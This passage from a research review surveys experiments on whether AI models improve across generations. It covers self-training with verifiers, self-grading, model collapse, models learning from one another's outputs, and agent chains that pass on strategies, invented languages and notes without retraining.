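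The tasks resemble a spreadsheet feature that works out a rule from examples. The model might see that "Ada Lovelace" becomes "A. Lovelace", along with one other example, and have to write a short program that makes the same change to any name. Strozzi created the tasks by writing random programs and running them on made-up names, dates, email addresses and codes. This made new problems easy to produce and check, but hard to solve. A random wrong program fitted the visible examples only 0.5% of the time.

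The starting model was a version of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, that had been trained on programs with up to three parts. In each round, the current model attempted new tasks, and the checker kept the programs that also worked on examples the model had not seen. The next model was trained on those programs. The easy test had programs with up to three parts, and the hard test up to four.

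| Model | Easy, 8 attempts | Easy, 64 attempts | Hard, 8 attempts | Hard, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model solved more tasks than the starting model with eight attempts and fewer with 64. Strozzi repeated the whole process four times, and the starting model did better with 64 attempts every time on both tests. Average gains also shrank from the first round to the second, from 7.2 to 1.9 percentage points on the easy test and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the hard test. By both criteria, self-training amplified what the model could do, but the gains did not compound.

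Strozzi also found that apparent new abilities can result from sampling error. The starting model seemed unable to solve some types of task because it had failed all three to five test examples of each. When tested on more examples, it solved 5% to 38% of them. A rise from zero is therefore weak evidence of a new ability unless researchers have tested the starting model thoroughly.

The crossover is convincing for this set-up, but two rounds with one small model are not enough to show that self-training never compounds. The design also left out part of the ratchet, because each model trained only on the latest round's programs and not on the earlier ones the checker had confirmed. Strozzi chose this to make any collapse easy to see, but keeping all the confirmed programs might have preserved some of the lost variety. A lineage can also keep making discoveries beyond the starting model's reach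 at a falling rate, so the comparison at 64 attempts is better evidence than the slowdown about whether knowledge accumulates at all.

### Models that grade themselves

Many problems have no exact checker, so developers may ask the model to judge its own answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared this with training on true answers. In their puzzles, the solver has to work out which people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The table shows the best results for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion weights, on puzzles with two to eight people.

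| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round of self-grading | 40.7% |
| One round, with answers revised after feedback | 42.2% |
| Three rounds of self-grading | 44.1% |
| Self-grading on easy puzzles, then harder ones | 44.8% |
| True answers on easy puzzles, then harder ones | 53.3% |

Self-grading helped, but the gains shrank over successive rounds, from 9.7 points to 2.6 to 0.8. The last gain depended on a lucky choice of settings, since three of the four versions of the third round scored lower than the best model from the second. Pass@32 stayed largely unchanged after self-grading, so the model mainly became more consistent at producing solutions it could already find.

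Larger models graded their own work better. Self-grading barely helped a model with one billion weights, but it raised the score of a 12-billion-weight model from 47.5% to 52.8% when the model revised its answers after feedback. Using true answers instead raised it to 53.6%. More capable models might therefore need outside checks less, although the comparison covered only three sizes and one kind of puzzle. When Qi and colleagues trained the four-billion-weight model on more open-ended problems, it gained only 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another. They suspect that the model could not tell sound reasoning from plausible mistakes.

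Over more rounds, a model trained on self-graded answers can get worse rather than level off. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a method in which one model writes questions and another answers each of them several times. The most frequent answer counts as correct. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked in round 4 and was clearly declining from round 9. Treating the most frequent answer as correct is a form of conformist copying, and it strengthens a mistake if the model makes that mistake more often than it answers correctly.

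Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of new information. After each round, they trained a small language model on the questions and answers and measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. This difference in difficulty reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. They describe three phases: new information raises accuracy, the new information runs out, and the self-training model deteriorates as it keeps training on what it can already produce. Their measure is useful as a warning, but it doesn't test whether the text is correct, so a new kind of error would also count as information.

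### Verifiers that see only part of the picture

An outside verifier can also cause harm if its own data are narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations, such as hospitals, that cannot share their records. Each might generate synthetic data and keep the examples that most resemble its own cases. A hospital that rarely treats children could then reject realistic children's records because they look unusual.

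Filtering can undo the protection that comes from keeping old data. In the mathematical model that Qiao and colleagues use, a filter that favours examples close to one ideal shrinks variety towards zero even if every generation trains on all data so far. Variety falls at least as fast as *t*^−*ψ*, where *t* is the number of rounds and *ψ*, which is positive here, reflects how strongly the filter narrows the data. If *ψ* were 0.5, at least half of the variety would be gone after four rounds and at least 90% after 100. Real filters may be less narrow than this one.

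Qiao and colleagues then divided three sets of images unevenly among ten parties and retrained image generators for ten rounds. Some of the filters they tested compared new images with a party's own images. Others used a pooled reference, built from all ten parties' data without the parties exchanging images. The table shows the distance from real images, so lower is better.

| Selection | Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | Objects and animals (STL-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
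|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Local references, three filters | 102 to 116 | 89 to 131 | 87 to 92 |
| Pooled references, two filters | 71 to 85 | 65 to 69 | 69 to 75 |

Two of the three local filters did worse than random selection for objects and animals, but all three did somewhat better than random for faces, so a narrow verifier is not always harmful. Pooled references produced the best results in all three sets. Access to more varied data mattered more than the choice among these filters.

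### Evidence of gains beyond the starting model

Several researchers have found that reinforcement learning with automatic checks can extend what a model can do. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write specifications, which state precisely what a program must do, in a form that a computer can run. The paper tests a model with 27 billion weights on about 300 problems, before and after reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 85.7% and the trained model 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. With only eight attempts per problem, the trained model solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256.

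This is the opposite of Strozzi's crossover and would count as compounding by Strozzi's definition. The trained model's lead shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, so the starting model might catch up if given thousands of attempts. But the lead shrank partly because the trained model was running out of problems to solve.

Strozzi describes another opposing case, ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on varied tasks with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. They limited how far the model could move from a reference version and periodically reset that reference. The trained model did better at every K and solved some problems that the starting model failed however often it tried. It also handled larger versions of a graph-colouring puzzle than it had trained on. According to *AuXSpec*, such long training expanded the range of problems the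 model could solve most where the starting model was weak.

Some evidence for crossovers may also be misleading, because pass@K counts lucky guesses as successes. A model that picks at random among ten plausible answers has a 99.9% chance of including the right one in 64 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if the reasoning is also correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning helped at every K. This criticism applies to mathematics problems with short answers, but it does little to weaken Strozzi's result, since a program that works on many unseen examples is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

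The broadest comparison favours amplification. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were before reinforcement learning, using mathematics and physics problems and a fixed limit on the length of each answer. Yang divided the improvement into three parts:

- finishing, which means reaching an answer before the limit;
- reliability, which means being right more often after finishing;
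- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases.

When the length limit was tight, 82% of the change came from finishing. When the starting model had enough room, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems. Yang resampled the answers or read the reasoning for 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up. One of the 20 models was a later version of ProRL, and its whole gain on physics came from finishing when it was tested at the length limit used in its training.

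Yang's results make it doubtful that typical reinforcement learning greatly expands what models can do, but they do not contradict *AuXSpec*. All 20 models had started as reasoning models, and Yang notes that earlier distillation had already expanded their abilities, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. Yang also mainly tested subjects in which the starting models were already competent, whereas writing executable specifications is a more specialised skill.

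### Conditions for going beyond the starting reach

The comparisons at large K differ in more than one respect. The row for Yue and colleagues (2025) follows Yang's description of their work.

| Study | Training and checking | Most attempts compared | Result at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strozzi | Two rounds on programs that pass an exact check | 64 | Starting model leads |
| Qi and colleagues | Self-grading | 32 | Little change |
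| Yue and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 1,024 | Starting model leads |
| *AuXSpec* | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 256 | Trained model leads |

The effect of the verifier is the best established, because Feng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues changed only the verifier. An accurate outside check improves results, and without one a lineage tends to stall or decline. But an exact check is not sufficient, since Strozzi had one and found only amplification. The other likely conditions are less certain because the evidence for them comes from comparing different studies. The starting model needs room to improve, and training may have to continue for a long time, with measures that preserve variety and let the model learn from failed attempts.

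The supply of problems probably matters too, because a model gets no useful signal from problems it always fails and has little to learn from those it always solves. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.16% chance of finding a solution to learn from if it makes 16 attempts during training. If practice on easier, related problems raises its success rate to 1%, that chance becomes 15%. One gain then makes the next more likely, which is how amplification on easy problems could turn into compounding on hard ones. Qi and colleagues saw a small version of this when training on puzzles with two or three people roughly doubled the model's success on puzzles with six to eight, from 10% to about 20%.

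This example also shows that a model's "reach" depends on how many attempts it gets. The starting model would have only a 2.5% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts, so researchers testing at that number would probably count the problem as out of reach. With 100,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly find a solution. Whether the later success counts as amplification or compounding depends partly on the chosen K. Making a solution 100 times as common can matter a great deal in practice, even if it was never impossible.

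New problems also have to cover what the model does badly. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training on synthetic data made Llama-3-8B better at some skills it already had, such as solving problems about money, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra. A model that chooses its own problems tends to write more of the kind it can already solve. Luo and colleagues instead used the model's failures to decide which problems to generate, and selected those on which its plausible answers disagreed. This raised Qwen-3-4B's average score on four tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% using human-written data. But a strong outside model supplied the answers, so the gain may partly come from that model.

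AlphaGo Zero is a clearer case of compounding because it had both an exact check and a steady supply of suitable problems. The rules of Go determined who had won, and because it played against itself, its opponent improved whenever it did. Mathematics and programming also offer exact checks, but someone or something has to keep finding problems just beyond what the model can do.

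## Experiments on several models trained on one another's outputs

A lineage that trains on its own outputs needs a source of new information, and another model can sometimes provide it. Text that contains nothing new for the model that wrote it may be very informative to a model with different training data. If one model has been trained on chemistry and another on law, each can learn the other's subject. After that, they have little left to exchange, and models that keep training on the same pool of text may come to share mistakes as well as knowledge.

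### Pooling what different models know

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, argue that models probably train on one another's outputs without anyone planning it. They found large overlaps in the training data that developers had described publicly. The GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi families all used parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and several also used Wikipedia and collections of books. When developers updated a model, they typically reused old data and added newer web text. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI now writes up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. The overlap is well documented for older models, but developers have given few details since 2023, so the amount of other models' text in current training sets can only be inferred.

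In Vu and colleagues' mathematical model, each developer has some private data and some shared public data. In every generation, all the models add synthetic data to a common pool, and each then trains on a mixture of its original data and the pool. They prove that a model can learn something that its own data contain no information about, as long as another developer's data do.

Suppose the true size of some effect is 10. Model A has data on the effect and estimates 10, while model B has none and starts at 0. Both contribute equally to a pool of outputs. B trains only on the pool, and A trains half on the pool and half on its original data. Ignoring random error, B moves to 5 in the next generation and A drops to 7.5. After two more generations B is at 7.2 and A at 8.6, and both eventually reach 10 because A's training always includes the original data. A's estimate therefore gets worse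 for a while as B's improves. If both trained only on the pool, they would settle at 5, the average of their first estimates, and random errors would build up around that value.

Vu and colleagues also trained three copies of OPT-350m, a language model with 350 million weights, for 15 generations. One copy specialised in general science questions, one in school mathematics and one in school science. The researchers compared the copies by their loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the right answer. When the copies trained only on original data, the general science copy had a loss of about 3 on the mathematics questions, compared with about 2 for the mathematics copy. When half of the training data came from the pool, the general science copy's loss on those questions fell to about 2. The copies became similarly good at the other subjects too.

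The copies caught up with the specialists but did not surpass them, so this is evidence that knowledge spreads but not that it accumulates. A lower loss also does not mean that such a small model could solve the mathematics problems. Each copy wrote its synthetic text in response to prompts from its own specialist dataset, so questions written by people influenced what the copies learned from one another.

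### Too few models and too many

If models can learn from one another, dividing the available data among several models might work better than training one model on all of it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text. They divided the text equally, without overlap, among one, two, four or 16 identical copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, every copy continued passages from its own part of the text. Hodel and West then shuffled all the output together and trained each copy on an equal share. They measured the copies' average perplexity on separate Wikipedia text.

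The single model did best at first, because it had seen all the original text, but then deteriorated quickly. The 16 models started badly, with only a sixteenth of the text each, and improved as they trained on one another's output. Averaged over the ten rounds, four models did best, both for OPT-125m and for GPT-2, an OpenAI model of about the same size. With only two rounds, one model would have done best.

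Hodel and West explain the result by arguing that training text helps a model if it is closer to the truth than what the model already knows, and harms it if it is further away. A model's own output is rarely closer, but another model's output may be, at least on topics that only the other model has seen. Dividing the data among the models preserves these differences, but if it is divided too finely, each model starts out knowing too little to catch up in ten rounds.

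The best number of models is not always four. With OPT-350m, the best number after ten rounds was 16, the largest that Hodel and West tried, because the larger models deteriorated more in small groups. With OPT-125m, the best number was still rising when they extended the experiment to 20 rounds. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with original text in every round reduced the damage, especially for the single model, but hardly changed the best number.

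Adding models helped only if they differed from one another. Two identical models trained on the same data did not avoid the decline, but pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2 worked better than pairing either with a copy of itself. This fits Henrich's model of skill, in which extra learners add little if they all make the same mistakes. Ten commercial models trained on much the same web pages may therefore offer far less protection against decline than ten trained on different pages.

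### Networks of models

In Hodel and West's experiment, every model drew equally on all the others. Commercial exchanges are less even, since a small company may train on a large company's outputs but not the other way round. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents the models as a network, in which arrows show whose synthetic data each model trains on and in what proportion.

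The first question is whether a settled network will recover from a small disturbance, such as an error in one model. Each model can enlarge or shrink an error that reaches it through synthetic data. Suppose an error passes from model A to model B, which enlarges it 1.5 times, and then back to A. If A halves it, the error is now 0.75 times its original size and eventually fades. If A only reduces it to 0.8 times, the error is 1.2 times its original size and can keep growing. The proof that a network is stable requires the product of these factors to be below 1 around every loop, as well as a similar condition on the network as a whole, so one loop that fails can remove the guarantee for all the models. This sets a threshold for guaranteed stability, not for accumulation, and a network that fails it may still be stable in practice.

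Wei and colleagues also calculate how much variety survives between models that start with different real data. If the links are symmetric and each model reproduces its training mixture accurately, the remaining share is at most

1 / (1 + *λμ*)²,

where *λ* is the amount of synthetic data relative to real data and *μ* measures how well connected the network is. Suppose four models use equal amounts of real and synthetic data, so *λ* = 1. If each draws equally on the output of all four, *μ* is 1 and at most 25% of the variety remains. If they instead form two pairs, and each model takes only a tenth of its synthetic data from the other pair and splits the rest between itself and its partner, *μ* is 0.2 and up to 69% can remain. Weak links between groups thus preserve differences that close contact would remove.

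Experiments with four image generators gave broadly consistent results. Image quality fell in every network as the share of synthetic data rose. When the generators had different kinds of pictures, such as only cats and deer or only dogs and frogs, their outputs generally became alike faster in denser networks. Generators that retrained in isolation did not converge, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability, with each deteriorating in its own way. Variety between models is not useful if it reflects different errors rather than different knowledge.

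### Balancing imitation and independent learning

In these experiments, nobody selected the better outputs, and the models had no way to discover things for themselves. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave their learners both selection and a means of discovery. They describe their work as the first to present general models in which cultural accumulation emerges from reinforcement learning. The agents were small neural networks, not language models, and had three tasks: guessing a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals on a grid in the right order, and finding a short route through cities whose positions were partly hidden.

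While learning, each new agent could watch the best agent from the previous generation. The chance of seeing this demonstrator fell steadily from 100% to zero over the new agent's lifetime, so the new agent had to manage alone by the end. It received rewards only for its own performance, never for copying. In one version, each generation was a new network trained from scratch. In the other, the weights stayed fixed, and each agent learned within a single episode by updating its internal memory.

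The baseline was a single agent with as much experience as all the generations combined. In the digit task, newly trained networks outperformed this agent after one generation of accumulation, although the agent had trained for as long as five generations. Successive generations also outperformed the single agent in the grid task. One version of the route task lacks this comparison because the single agent failed to learn.

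Because the comparison held experience equal, this result is better evidence of a ratchet than a rising score alone. But part of the gain came from starting with a fresh network. A network that trains for a long time can get stuck in patterns it learned early, and resetting some of its layers also improved a single agent. Combining accumulation with resets worked better than either alone, so learning from predecessors added to the gain from resets.

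The agents that learned within an episode first had to learn how to use a demonstrator. To teach them this, Cook and colleagues used an expert that could see hidden information, and deliberately made it fallible. Agents relied on the expert too much and explored too little if it was too accurate, but never learned to benefit from others if it was too random. The best level of accuracy depended on the task and was higher for the grid, where an agent had to find and follow the demonstrator. Nakata and Takezawa's simulated teachers likewise produced more accumulation when they sometimes varied their route.

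In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) found a similar balance in language models. Eight copies of a model with half a billion weights practised puzzles in arithmetic, logic and other subjects, and a program checked their answers. In each round, every copy trained on eight questions, using its own answers to some and other copies' answers to the rest.

| Questions with answers from other copies | Total reward over training |
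|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 562 |
| 2 of 8 | 854 |
| 4 of 8 | 1,093 |
| 6 of 8 | 946 |

Borrowing half of the answers gave 94% more reward than borrowing none. When copies borrowed six of eight answers, their performance rose and fell sharply as they learned and forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that weaker copies' answers held back stronger copies, and that the pool got worse when all the copies took a lot from it and contributed little. The comparison somewhat favours sharing, because copies could discard uninformative answers from the pool but had to train on all of their own. In a public trial with thousands of volunteers' computers and no such filter, the same model still gained from sharing, but a newer and stronger model did about as well alone as it did with sharing.

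### Solutions that every peer must approve

Zhuang's system, POLIS, relies on the models themselves to check answers. It works in five steps:

1. A generator writes problems near the limit of what the models can currently solve.
2. Four different models, with one to four billion weights each, solve them independently.
3. Every model except the author checks each solution, and a single rejection is enough to discard it.
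4. The models rank the approved solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best enter a shared memory.
5. After 1,024 approved solutions have accumulated, the models train on the memory, and the cycle repeats.

Unanimous approval is a strict filter if the models checking the solutions make different mistakes. Suppose each checker passes 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If three checkers err independently, 73% of right solutions and only 0.8% of wrong ones get through. A right solution is then 91 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, compared with 4.5 times with one checker. If all three always make the same mistakes, they filter no better than one.

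The next table gives each model's average score on three mathematics tests and one test of graduate-level science. The third column gives the score from the best of six methods that train a model without peers.

| Model | Before training | Best method without peers | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
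| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

The gains range from 8.8 to 18.9 points over the starting models and from 2.9 to 6.5 points over the best method without peers. The six methods also generate and select data differently, so peers may not explain the whole difference. Groups of models of different sizes improved faster than groups of similarly sized models and levelled off at a higher score.

Zhuang then removed one part of the system at a time.

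| Part removed | Average score of the four models |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8 |
| Peer approval | 37.8 |
| Training on the memory | 45.5 |
| Ranking by quality | 47.8 |
| Shared memory | 49.6 |
| Problem generator | 52.8 |
| Outside check that limits difficulty | 53.3 |
| Adjustment of difficulty | 53.6 |

Before any training, the four models averaged 41.5, so without peer approval they ended up worse than they started. This supports Zhuang's claim that verification is the main part of this ratchet. The effects of the other parts suggest that keeping good solutions in both the memory and the weights also matters.

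After training with POLIS, three of the four models scored above 51.8, the initial score of the strongest model, Gemma3-4B. Gemma itself improved by 8.8 points, so the group did more than bring weaker members up to Gemma's level. But the gains may still reflect amplification rather than new knowledge, because one of the four starting models may already have solved the same problems occasionally. Zhuang did not compare the trained models with the starting models' pooled attempts at large K, which would be necessary to rule out amplification.

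Training every model on the same memory could also remove the differences that make peer approval useful, as Zhuang acknowledges. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and Tenenbaum, 2025) avoided this by training copies of one model on separate sets of data drawn from their interactions. The copies specialised, kept different ways of reasoning and improved for many more rounds than a single model trained on its own output.

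### Sharing answers that pass an exact check

When an exact checker is available, models can learn from one another's attempts without needing one another's approval. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of different models on mathematics problems and let each learn from both models' answers. The table shows average scores on seven tests for two of the pairs. Each model that trained alone generated twice as many answers, so that it had as many to learn from as a model in a pair.

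| Model | Before | Alone, twice the answers | Simple sharing | Adjusted sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.8 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 60.1 |

Simple sharing was worse than training alone and left the first pair worse than before any training. One reason is that reinforcement learning compares each answer with an average. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, their joint average is 50%, so the strong model's ordinary answers look better than usual and the weak model's look worse. The adjusted method corrects the average for each model's ability. It also gives more weight to stronger models' answers and less to answers the learner would be very unlikely to write.

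With these corrections, the stronger model in each pair also improved. In the second pair, the smaller model had the higher success rate on 627 of 7,424 problems (8.4%), so the stronger model could still learn from it. The smaller model scored 49.3 when its partner was also learning, compared with 45.2 when the partner's weights stayed fixed. Three models from different developers, trained together, scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher than models that each trained alone on three times as many of their own answers.

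This is stronger evidence than POLIS provides that other models add something, because the comparison accounts for the number of answers. As with POLIS, the scores do not rule out amplification.

Models can also supply problems for their peers, as in *PopuLoRA* (2026), which trains a population of teachers and students together. With four of each, even the weakest member averaged 43.6% on tests of programming and mathematics, compared with 42.3% for the baseline. A larger population was not clearly better. The best member's score on each test averaged 47.1% with four teachers and four students, and 44.8% with eight of each.

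## Experiments on agents that pass on text without training

Training a model on another model's text changes both its weights and its later writing, so it is hard to tell how much the text alone contributes. Some researchers therefore keep the weights fixed and pass only stories, strategies, instructions or notes from one agent to the next. If later agents in such a chain consistently behave differently from earlier ones, the cause must be the text they received.

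Language models easily meet two of Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria for cumulative culture because they can change a text and pass it on. The experiments differ mainly in whether they also show improvement and whether that improvement continues.

### Texts that drift towards typical values

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, modelled chains of agents on the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The first agent received a text written by a person, and each later agent received the previous agent's output, for 50 steps. Each chain used one of three instructions throughout, telling agents to rephrase the text, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. The experiment covered six models and 20 starting texts, with five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction.

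At each step, the researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. These properties tended to move towards typical values, which Perez and colleagues call attractors. To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value after 50 steps from its starting value:

end = *I* + *s* × start.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the calculation converges from any starting value to the attractor, *I* / (1 − *s*). The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. After 50 steps, a gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.58. After another 50 steps they are at 0.46 and 0.52, close to the attractor at 0.5.

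Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. Attractors were strongest when agents continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell almost to zero. Other attractors depended on the model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. Comparing models after a single step could also be misleading. When agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

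An attractor resembles the shared prior on which Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners converge, but this method only describes where texts end up, without assuming that models reason by the rules of probability. A single line can also be too simple, as with both Llama3 models, where positivity split into two clusters that one average position describes poorly.

These results may not apply well to current models, because all six date from 2024 or earlier. Attractors may weaken as models improve, since GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B had weaker ones than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes similar convergence when models repeatedly rewrite code, but also cites research on agents whose repeated outputs can diverge. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the effect of repeated rewriting underexplored.

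The telephone-game chains pass on changes, but nothing makes the texts better at any task. They therefore show cultural change without a ratchet.

### Separating selection from rewriting

Selection might turn such changes into improvements. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) has 12 copies of one model play the Donor Game. In each round, a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice as much. Everyone gains if all agents are generous, but each does better in the short run by keeping what it has. Donors can see how the recipient treated its last partner, and some of what happened before that. After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and write their own modified versions.

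Over ten generations, average resources rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell for GPT-4o and changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of five runs. In those runs, first-generation agents had donated 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold of initial cooperation below which a group inevitably becomes mutually selfish. Five runs are too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual relationship.

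Strategies also became more complicated, which did not necessarily make them better. One of Claude's tenth-generation strategies called for larger donations in the last 14% of rounds, although agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

Cooperation may have risen because generous agents became richer and survived more often, or because Claude made strategies more generous whenever it rewrote them. Boyd and Richerson would call the second process guided variation. Cooperation could still accumulate this way, but the model's habits, rather than competition, would determine its direction. In the best run for Claude, new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o's new agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule out guided variation.

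Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, addressed the problem by adding a condition without selection. They ran populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. One market charged agents for wrong answers, and the other charged them for every token they wrote. Bankrupt agents disappeared, and Sonnet 4.6 wrote prompts for their replacements by varying those of the most profitable survivors. In the condition without selection, the researchers replaced two random agents per round with rewritten copies of other random agents.

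The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

About half of the 57-point rise in the first market could have come from a bias in how Sonnet 4.6 rewrites prompts, because accuracy also rose by 29 points without selection (last row). The size of this bias is uncertain, since the rise without selection was not statistically significant. The 29 points may also overstate the effect of the bias in the first market, which replaced only 0.74 agents per round and so rewrote fewer prompts than the run without selection. In the second market, selection clearly overcame any such bias.

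Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote out fewer steps made more mistakes. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Selection also reduced variety. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection. The agents did not know the payment rule and received no feedback, so they could not have been pursuing profit deliberately.

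If performance means profit, inherited changes improved it in both markets, even though the second market made the agents nearly useless at arithmetic. It is less clear whether the improvements were repeated, because average profit also rises when one good prompt spreads through the population. Claude's successful groups in the Donor Game are better evidence of repeated improvement, since new agents kept modifying the strategies they inherited and average resources grew over several generations.

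### Shared artifacts and invented languages

*TerraLingua* starts with twenty agents on a simulated grid with scarce food and sets them no task to get better at. The agents live for at most 100 time steps and can reproduce. They can also leave texts, such as maps, rules and plans, for others to read and revise. In one run, notes about first encounters developed into proposals for collaboration and then into a detailed plan for sharing energy.

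In a control condition, agents could write artifacts but not see them afterwards. The table compares this condition with the main one, with results averaged over five runs of each. The complexity score combines vocabulary, grammar and how hard the text is to compress or predict.

| Measure | Readable artifacts | Unreadable artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Complexity score | 0.68 | 0.60 |
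| Time steps the population lasted | 1,671 | 2,251 |

When artifacts were readable, the longest chains of descent averaged 175 steps. This number is approximate because a language model inferred who had built on what. Most artifacts repeated earlier ones closely enough to score zero for novelty, and just 0.21% scored as highly novel.

Agents therefore changed artifacts, passed them on and kept extending them, but it is doubtful that this improved the agents' performance. Populations that could not read artifacts lasted longer, possibly because their agents had less to process. However, agents that could read artifacts shared energy more often and were less aggressive, so whether artifacts helped depends on the measure.

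The invented languages in *GlossoGen* had a clearer benefit. Two agents treat an alien patient, one seeing its symptoms and the other holding the manual. They share a limit of 150 characters per round but can discuss their mistakes at any length between rounds. One GPT-5.4 pair came to write "@L12gA" for sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left. Pairs that couldn't hold these discussions generally failed.

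After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent that saw the symptoms. The newcomer could read up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions in which the original pair had defined its language. Newcomers succeeded more often when they had read more rounds, and some asked their partner what a code meant. Some languages were much easier to pass on than others. With one Opus 4.7 language, the original pair would have succeeded in 94% of later rounds, but the pair with a newcomer succeeded in 55%. Llama-3.3-70B, which never developed a language of its own, had some success with languages built by Sonnet 4.6, though much less than stronger newcomers.

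The agents created useful languages, but they passed each one on only once. No later agent improved a language and taught the improved version to another. These findings support the paper's claim that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture, but they don't show the whole process.

### Notes about hidden rules

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested accumulation more directly. An agent explores a small text-based world whose rules it does not know, and scores from 0 to 5 based on how close it gets to a hidden goal. It then writes a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent, which faces the same rules in a different layout. Liu compared chains of eight agents with a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything. The table shows average scores across 56 worlds for three OpenAI models. The two middle columns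 cover the fifth to eighth attempts.

| Model | No information | Chain | Single agent | Told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |

The chains meet all four core criteria, because agents added to the notes they inherited and average scores kept rising until the last generation. But the ratchet was inefficient, since for these three models the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt. By contrast, the agents in Cook and colleagues' experiments outperformed a single learner with the same total experience. Liu also cites a study by Tessler and colleagues (2021) in which chains of people learned new video games about as fast as individuals did.

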